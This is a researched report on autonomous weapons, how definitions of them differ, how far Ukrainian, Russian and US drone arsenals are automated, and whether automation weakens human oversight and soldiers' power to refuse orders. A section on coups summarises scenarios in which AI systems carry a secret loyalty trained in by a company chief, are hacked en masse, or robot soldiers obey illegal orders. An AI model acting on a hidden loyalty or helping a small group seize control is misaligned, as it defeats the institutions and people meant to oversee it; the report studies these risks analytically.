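# Automated Weapons, the Concentration of Lethal Force in States and the Loss of Human Oversight

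## What counts as an automated weapon, and who is supposed to oversee it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A state's automated arsenal is its stock of both and the software and networks that direct them.

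Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, dates from 1980, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and more than twenty states besides the US now use it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and the Israeli Harpy drone among other older weapons that can fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Most of these weapons shoot at missiles, radars or warships in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now expanding the range of targets a weapon can recognise and the range of places where a commander might want to use it.

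### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain. A person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide to attack it, engage it (apply force) and assess the result. When a machine "decides", it fires because its inputs meet a condition that people set earlier, which need not involve any deliberation.

A landmine is the crudest automated weapon. People choose where to lay it, and a pressure plate or other sensor then detonates it. Contact replaces finding and identifying a target, and the mine does not track or assess anything. It may explode years after the people who laid it have left.

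According to Sari, the Phalanx gun can carry out a whole engagement without help from its operator. It looks for incoming missiles, judges which ones are threats, follows them, shoots at them and checks whether it has destroyed them. A homing missile automates much less. The crew finds and identifies the target and decides to fire, and the missile's seeker then follows the target and steers. Some missiles lock on only after launch, so the crew relies on aim and timing to make sure the seeker can detect only the intended target when it switches on.

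A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Harpy, for example, can circle for up to nine hours, searching for radar emissions, and attack without supervision. The think tank CEPA calls its behaviour predictable because a person presets the search area and radio frequencies. These settings make the type of target predictable, but the operator does not know which radar the Harpy will attack or when.

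Drones with terminal guidance fly under a pilot's control until the last stretch. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons that can continue to the target and hit it if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. He adds that the drone may carry a library of permitted targets. A drone that stays on the object its pilot marked is only tracking and engaging, but one that may search the library for another match is also identifying and deciding.

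| Weapon | Find | Identify | Track | Decide | Engage | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Machine, by contact | Machine, crudely | No one | Machine | Machine | No one |
| Phalanx gun | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Homing missile | Person | Person | Machine | Person | Machine | Person |
| Harpy | Machine, in a preset area | Machine, by radio signal | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
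| Drone with terminal guidance | Person | Person | Person, then machine | Person | Machine | Person |

Even the tasks in the cells marked "machine" involve some human work. Sari points out that people normally choose the category of target, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon then finds an instance of it. Many existing weapons select targets by themselves if "selecting a target" means only finding the instance, but that definition leaves out the human choice of category. If selecting includes that choice, no existing weapon does it entirely by itself. Sari prefers to ask how the operator and the system divide the work, which seems the more useful question.

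### The definitions and where they part

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, had "human operator", but removing "human" changed little because the 2023 version defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

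The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war and promotes the laws of war, begins its definition with nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these weapons as ones that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". It adds that, after activation, sensor readings trigger the force whenever they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

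The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a sensor triggers them and no one chooses the victim, but the Pentagon excludes them from its directive. A mine arguably meets the American definition too, so the disagreement is more about coverage than wording. It still makes a large difference to any count of the world's autonomous weapons, because a count using the ICRC's test would have to include minefields.

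Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. The Pentagon classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view. The ICRC also excludes weapons that merely lock on to "pre-defined targets" from its definition of autonomous weapons. But a seeker that switches on in flight and homes in on whatever matches a signature closely resembles the sensor-and-profile mechanism in that definition, so a lawyer could argue for either classification.

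The American definition is also hard to apply to groups of targets. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one. A person selected the formation but not the individual tanks the drones now find, and the drones may not be able to tell whether those tanks ever belonged to it.

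A group of government experts works on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed to characterise *lethal* autonomous weapon systems as weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. According to an automatic UN transcript, the Chair explained that whether a system fits this description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The Chair also distinguished attacks on a formation that the attackers have picked out themselves from attacks in which the machine picks targets from within a class. A weapon falls within the characterisation only if the machine picks the targets.

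The capability test covers weapons that the Pentagon's definitions leave ambiguous. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose operators have orders never to let it, seems to fit both definitions.

A separate dispute is whether the UN wording covers too much. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that "operating together" is looser than the earlier draft's "functionally integrated". In a network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a distant launcher fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the characterisation might make a sensor that is not itself a weapon part of one, because it could supply data for an attack. The Chair replied that the two phrases mean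 the same thing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written when the text was still a draft, calls it "workable and principled" and asks states not to narrow it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three simpler terms describe how much control a person has over the weapon. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. A person *on the loop* watches the weapon and can stop it. If no one can intervene in time, people are *out of the loop*.

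In-the-loop weapons correspond roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class. On-the-loop weapons correspond to what it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which still count as autonomous even though a person can override them. However, *Warfare*, a 2026 reference entry on AI in war, treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. *Warfare* also considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area and that a commander can switch on and off. It concludes that the switch does not put the commander on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and people react far too slowly to keep up with it. If time is the test, the answer depends on the situation. The same switch may give real control over a gun that fires once an hour but almost none over one that fires within seconds of seeing a target.

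A weapon's hardware also doesn't determine which category it belongs to. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, able to intervene while the drone carries out the whole mission. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must approve each engagement. A change of orders, perhaps with a change of software, could move the Altius from one category to the other without any visible change. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which category applies, as with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

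American policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*), though many people believe it does. The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which sets no minimum human role for every attack. Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but people also disagree about what it means.

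### Software that proposes targets

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" suit a weapon that a person fires or watches, but much of the work in a modern attack happens earlier. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn distinguish the decision to begin an operation, the targeting process, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. Decision-support systems are part of the targeting process. They propose or rank targets or actions for a person to approve. US Central Command used one, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war with Iran.

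Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the ICRC's definition covers such software, because it applies no force. Sari defends this distinction by arguing that a machine that applies force is a weapon, so the law on weapons governs it. He also expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will do only the late stages of target selection, such as matching an object against a profile, after people or other systems have narrowed down the possible targets.

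But that is a reason to pay attention to the other systems. Suppose software picks a building out of thousands, an officer approves it after a brief look, and a pilot bombs it with an ordinary guided bomb. No autonomous weapon took part, and a person was in the loop twice, yet the software may have supplied nearly all the reasons for the attack. If it misidentified a clinic as a command post, the pilot may have no way to notice. A flaw in the software can also affect every gun, aircraft and drone that receives targets from it, while a flaw in a loitering munition affects only that model.

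In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that an autonomous weapon should mean any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without a human operator. They want the US to build such software faster, so they are not proposing this definition to encourage restraint. The definition works best when software passes targets directly to a weapon. When a person still has to approve the targets, it leaves open how much oversight that approval provides, which is the harder problem with decision-support software.

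### Two kinds of oversight

"Human oversight" can mean operator oversight or institutional oversight. Operator oversight is the control that people who launch, supervise or approve a particular attack have over it. Institutional oversight is the control that the chain of command, legislatures, courts and the public have over the arsenal and its use. It includes budgets, test reports and lines of management. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new direct-reporting manager for unmanned systems in 2026. The order changed institutional oversight but not drone operators' control over attacks.

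Either kind of oversight can fail while the other works. For example, a president could start a secret drone campaign against a neighbouring country in which trained operators study every target without time pressure and refuse the doubtful ones. Operator oversight would be intact for each attack. But if the legislature knew nothing about the campaign, officials withheld the records and no court could hear a complaint, institutional oversight would have failed, because nobody outside a small circle could ask whether the campaign should exist.

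Suppose a parliament has debated and approved a warship's mission. Lawyers have reviewed the ship's close-in gun, engineers have tested it, and the captain will answer for its use before an inquiry. Several missiles approach at once, and the crew leaves the gun in automatic mode. It fires at all of them and also at a friendly aircraft flying through the same area, before anyone can reach the switch. No operator oversaw that shot, even though every institution had done its work.

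The two cases need different kinds of oversight, because requiring a person in the loop would do nothing about the secret campaign and a parliamentary vote would not have saved the aircraft.

### Three claims to test

The fear that automated arsenals remove human oversight contains three claims. One is that automation concentrates command over lethal force. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine, among them a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". With fewer people involved, fewer would be able to refuse an order or report a crime. The claim weakens if the people who leave the controls move to maintenance, intelligence or software jobs that give them real power to stop an attack.

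Another claim is that, with automation, people still approve proposals but no longer exercise judgement when they do. Testing this would require evidence of how often reviewers catch bad proposals, how long they have for each one, and what happens to officers who keep refusing. A rule requiring approval cannot settle the question, because people can follow it without exercising judgement.

The last claim is that automation makes accidents and unintended escalation more likely. The ICRC lists escalation among its concerns. Many identical weapons may share one flaw, and opposing systems may react to each other faster than people can intervene. But frightened and exhausted soldiers also shoot at the wrong targets, so a list of machine accidents is weak evidence for this claim unless someone compares it with what people did in the same job.

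## How automated are the arsenals of states today?

States now make millions of drones, and in most drone attacks a person still chooses the target. Since 2025, however, software has steered many drones through the last few hundred metres of their flight, and there is evidence that in a few cases it also chose the target. Governments mostly publish counts of drones, which are a poor guide to how automated the drones are.

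### Drone numbers in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine made about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and nearly five million in 2025, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian AI Drones Revolutionize Combat*, though both figures are rough. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into the target while watching through their cameras. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) puts yearly output at millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front.

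Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones the year before. A year later Ukraine was using about 30% more drones than Russia, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026).

Drones now carry out most of Ukraine's attacks. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that drones made up over 80% of strikes and had hit nearly 820,000 Russian targets in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* (2026). Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a higher share from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for the first half of 2026. Fedorov has a stake in the number because, as he told Kramer (2026) in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he had raised drones and other technological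 weapons from 60% to 90% of the weapons budget. Neither percentage distinguishes drones flown by pilots from drones that find their own targets.

The best early figure on autonomy comes from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS. She could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000, or roughly 0.5%, of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine contracted to buy in 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

### How jamming led to terminal guidance

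An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. A jammer drowns out both with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming is usually worst just before impact, because soldiers put jammers next to what they want to protect, and by then the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

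Terminal guidance gets round this. While the link still works, the pilot marks a target on the screen. A small onboard computer then tracks the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it.

One widely used module, the TFL-1, guides an FPV drone over its final 400 to 500 metres. All of its first ten test launches hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, but ten launches is a very small sample. A drone fitted with the module costs $448, only slightly more than one without, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning*. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without such guidance.

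CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Ukrainian forces sometimes count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as successful, so part of that gain may come from a loose definition of success. Even half the gain would give an army a strong reason to adopt the technology.

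Jamming also affects satellite navigation, and both sides have responded with drones that compare the view from a camera with stored pictures of the ground. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes this on Russia's long-range Geran drones. American Tomahawk missiles used the same method in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the job of the roughly 20-kilogram unit on a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile.

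People often call a drone autonomous if it finds its own way to a place someone chose, even though it did not choose the target. In September 2026 a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia "fly autonomously", meaning that they followed pre-programmed routes.

Jamming does not always remove the pilot from control. Ukraine and Russia have responded to it in large part with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands with no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. StrategyPage's figures from April 2026 are much lower, at 32% of drones for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, perhaps because they are older and cover whole armies.

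### How many strikes use it

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of all strikes that use terminal guidance. The best partial figure is for the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used over 10,000 of them against targets in Russia in the three months to September 2026, and most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

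Zelenskyy's total for 2025 averages about 205,000 targets hit per quarter. At that rate, 10,000 Hornets would account for at most 5% of a quarter's hits, so the overall share depends mainly on FPV drones. Axe dates large-scale AI targeting on FPVs to 2025 and on middle-strike drones to 2026, but gives no percentage for either.

Journalists and analysts describe the trend very differently. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In May 2026, *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) still described AI in Ukrainian weapons as "in its infancy" and most useful for recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank. Two months later, Axe found AI drones "everywhere". These accounts are consistent if terminal guidance spread quickly while machines that choose targets remained rare. Fedorov told Resilience Media that the ministry wanted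 machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones, so it had evidently not yet reached that goal.

### The United States

American programmes have also focused on buying in large numbers. In August 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. One of its first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a tablet. A later programme, Drone Dominance, set out to buy hundreds of thousands of small one-way attack drones by 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has since proposed spending $74 billion on drones and defences against them, about triple the earlier level. Because the sum covers both, it is a poor measure of how many attack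 drones the US will own.

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. It would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands normally run operations, while the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip the forces. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it could do some of the services' work itself, including buying weapons. Hegseth said he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

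A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare all this. Its two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. On 30 November they sent senior officials a memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo describes the command's mission as working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones it loses. This description covers quantity, price and speed of adaptation, but not how much the weapons will decide for themselves.

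The memo calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The plan was to consult Congress on the command's proposed powers by the end of 2026 and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. Vincent notes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. But West and Strasiser added that if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Parts of the reorganisation might therefore go ahead without a vote, which would weaken one form of institutional oversight. Congress still controls the money, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds depend on a budget bill that may not pass.

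### China, Israel and Turkey

Much less is publicly known about China's arsenal. In 2020 CETC, a state-owned electronics company, released a video of a truck launching dozens of loitering munitions. The video is good evidence that China can launch many drones at once, but it doesn't show how the drones would choose targets. China's manufacturing industry could greatly increase the number it can launch.

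For decades, Israel has had the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that chooses its own targets. A later relative, the Harop, gives a person more control because it sends video to an operator who can pick the target and call off the attack. In Gaza, Israel's most disputed automation has been in decision-support systems such as Lavender and the Gospel.

The most repeated claim that a machine has found and attacked people by itself concerns Turkey's Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives onto its target. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without requiring a data link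 to an operator.

The wording only weakly supports what many people concluded from it. "Remotely engaged" suggests that someone was at the controls, and "or" leaves it unclear which weapon made which attack. The remark about programming describes what the drone could do, not what it did on a given day. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 acting alone. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* cites the panel for the first use of a "truly autonomous killer robot" without mentioning these doubts.

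### Testing the claims of full autonomy

Later claims are stronger. One comes from the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who described a 2024 Ukrainian test to New Scientist two years later. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, according to Small Wars Journal. Human pilots then inspected the area with other drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

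If this is accurate, the drones chose their own victims within an area selected by people. But the only source is a man who makes such drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Inspecting the site after the attack could confirm that something had died there, but would be unlikely to reveal how the drones had selected it. Fedorov has since told Kramer about another drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not put it into mass production.

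The Hornet is harder to classify. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that once it enters Russian territory it can "independently select its target", according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). That would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Perhaps operators still mark most of the targets while they have a link to the drone, and the Hornet chooses its own only when the link is lost. The source who described the strikes as using "AI guidance and targeting" did not make clear whether the operators or the drones chose the targets. If only a tenth of those 10,000 Hornets picked their own targets, Ukraine carried out about a thousand autonomous attacks in three months.

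The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians near a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators and the New York Times worked out how the drone operated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence. The drones in the attack had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's signals, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone transmitted nothing. Experts who read the unencrypted data on one of the computers found terrain images for navigation and code specifying which kinds of object to recognise and attack.

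They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick out a propane tank there by itself. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

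Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian abuses. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed. Still, readable target code is far better evidence than anything made public about Libya.

Activists at UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 similarly said that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in some instances but had not been widely rolled out, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). These activists urgently want a treaty and have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, which makes their caution more credible. Their account could still be out of date if many Hornets select their own targets.

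### What outsiders cannot see

The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that Russia had not encrypted the computer. The other clues were much weaker. A drone without an antenna has no pilot at the end of its flight, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates does not need an antenna either. A powerful onboard computer may choose between targets or only follow the one an operator marked, and the final dive looks the same on film in both cases.

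CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies based in the United States. The count gives an idea of what the systems could compute and who supplied the chips, but not of what the software was programmed to do. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing hardware and programs already allow Russia to remove the operator who confirms the target. If so, a Russian unit could make a drone autonomous by changing one setting, as with the Altius.

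Analysts then have to infer the setting from how a weapon behaves. In early December 2026 Russia sent some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, although such drones work better at night. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin concluded that Russia was using the city to calibrate camera-based AI guidance (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). That is plausible, but he also thinks the raids were meant to frighten people, which would by itself explain the daylight.

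A state that keeps a person in the loop cannot easily prove it to outsiders, who would also struggle to catch a state that has quietly stopped doing so.

### What pushes people out

Jamming is the most obvious pressure to automate drones, and fibre-optic cables protect against it only at short range. A Hornet cannot trail 200 kilometres of fibre. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN explain that without a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of radio relays, a long-range drone under human control can attack only fixed places whose coordinates are already known. To hit a moving convoy, the drone has to find the convoy itself. Terminal guidance does not help, because no operator can see the target to mark it. Both armies therefore have a reason to let drones choose their own targets.

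Speed matters most in defence. Cheap attack drones now pose the same problem on land that the Phalanx handles at sea. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, "for now", according to Small Wars Journal. If dozens of drones arrive together, that human step will be the slowest part of the system.

The shortage of operators is real but easy to exaggerate. Five million drones a year is about 13,700 a day. If a crew could use five a day, Ukraine would need roughly 2,700 crews. Bondar and Mande counted three to six people per strike, which would put the total between 8,000 and 16,000 people. A large army can find that many, but finding enough good pilots is much harder, and so is flying hundreds of drones in the same minute when each needs its own crew.

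Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred missions with Swarmer, a program that coordinates a group of drones by letting them decide which one strikes first and adapt if one fails, according to Euromaidan Press. Pilots used to choose the order of attack, though this is a smaller decision than choosing the target. Andriy Kovalenko, a Ukrainian official, expects AI to gradually replace remote-control operators in many operations.

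Ukraine also rewards units for switching to drones with the TFL-1 module. Soldiers earn "e-points" for successful strikes and can exchange them for equipment, and crews who use these drones earn extra points. According to UNITED24 Media, each point is worth about $242 in gear, more than half the price of another drone.

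## Does automation let fewer people command lethal force?

So far, automation has barely reduced the number of people a ruler needs to use force. Even Ukraine's drone units need thousands of pilots, engineers and commanders. A ruler who wants to use force on a large scale still needs many armed people, and those people can refuse. The fear is that if jamming, speed and a shortage of pilots keep leading militaries to replace people with machines, machines could eventually do the work of those armed people, and the ruler would no longer have to worry about refusal.

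Scholars of protest have long held that refusal limits power. The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that no ruler can survive if subjects withdraw their consent. Martin (2021) explains in *Military-protester relations* that this includes the consent of police and troops, and of the people who supply them with food, energy and weapons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their institutions, describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow a government that badly mistreats the people they come from, or stand aside while others do it. The threat of a mutiny may restrain a ruler even if no soldier ever disobeys, so a record of refusals would miss part of the effect.

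A few leaders can already order the destruction of whole cities with nuclear weapons, which seems to contradict the claim that great force needs many people. But a ruler cannot use a warhead to clear a square or hold a parliament building, and exploding one in the capital would destroy what he wants to rule. Policing a population takes weapons that can threaten or kill some people and spare others, and until now that has mostly meant guns carried by soldiers and police. Small drones that can recognise their targets are much better suited to the job than missiles are.

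### What rulers pay for loyalty

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed, explains why rulers care what their supporters want. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. That coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship. A leader with a large coalition does best by providing things that everyone can use, such as roads and courts, while a leader with a small one can pay its members instead.

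A simplified example shows how little a dictator may have to pay for their loyalty. Suppose he has $1 billion a year to give away, a selectorate of 100,000 people and a coalition of 1,000. A challenger promises to share the whole billion among his own coalition, or $1 million each. But he can choose any 1,000 people from the selectorate, so a current member has only a 1 in 100 chance of being included, which makes the offer worth $10,000 to that member on average. The dictator can outbid the challenger by paying each member slightly more than $10,000, or about $10 million in all, and keep the rest.

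In 2016 the researcher Heather Roff applied this theory to autonomous weapons in an essay for the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that authoritarian governments would have strong reasons to buy such weapons for use at home. The people who carry out a ruler's violence want money and status in return, and the ruler has to fear their dissatisfaction. Weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity would not need these rewards. A ruler could also use the weapons to frighten members of the coalition into supporting him instead of paying them.

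But replacing the coalition could be dangerous for the ruler. In the standard theory, its members are sure of their places unless there is a coup. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) compares this with a version in which their places are equally uncertain with or without a coup, and finds that autocrats then offer them more. In the example, if a loyal member also had only a 1 in 100 chance of keeping his place, the dictator would have to match the challenger's $1 million. A general who sees the ruler buying robot guards has good reason to doubt he will be needed next year. The risk of a coup might therefore be greatest while the ruler is replacing people but still depends on them.

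Roff considered the objection that rulers need large bureaucracies and that machines cannot replace them. She agreed that people run institutions and want something in return, but replied that every past system of oppression had relied on human enforcers, so history is a poor guide to one that does not. Her reply is speculative, but her argument doesn't need full automation. A commenter on the essay pointed out that even remotely operated riot-control robots would reduce the number of loyalists a regime needs. The operators would be fewer than today's riot police and would work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small armed guard could watch them and digital records would show what each had done.

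### Coups without soldiers

The most detailed account of how this could end in a seizure of power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond what existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, but the report cited many researchers who thought it plausible within five or ten years.

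Coup plotters today have to persuade soldiers to cooperate. In established democracies, soldiers rarely cooperate, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. Forethought describes four ways military AI could remove this obstacle.

A badly designed chain of command could let a few people control an automated army. In one of the report's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. The chief executive of an AI company could also train a secret loyalty into its systems, which would pass the army's tests and later turn the weapons they control against the government. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over some of the army's machines and disable the rest,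 especially if most of them share the same flaws. Someone with automated laboratories and factories could also secretly build a private army, even in a country whose own forces were not automated.

The chain-of-command scenario needs the least capable technology, because it doesn't depend on deception or secret factories. As Forethought notes, existing military AI only follows instructions and leaves human operators to decide whether those instructions are legal. If a loitering munition's operators are removed, nobody at that point in the chain can question whether the people it is about to attack are rebels or voters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that states might even want their enemies to keep people in control of weapons, since people can feel compassion, and asks whether an AI system could be allowed to disobey as a compassionate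 person might.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents cannot be loyal in the human sense, because they cannot feel honour or commitment to a cause, and that they could break the law and undermine the regime that deployed them. By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies. This only works if the original really was loyal, because copies would share its hidden faults. However, a ruler who wants to clear a square needs obedience for only a few hours, which simpler machines without goals of their own may provide.

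### Does refusal protect anyone?

Losing soldiers' ability to refuse orders matters more if refusal affects outcomes. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, the odds of full success rather than failure were about 46 times higher with defections. If the odds were one to ten without defections, they would be more than four to one with them. For violent campaigns, defections made no significant difference.

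An estimate that large from 94 campaigns is bound to be imprecise. It also doesn't prove that refusal caused the victories, since soldiers may change sides when they see the government is finished. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data do not capture the order of events. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large defection.

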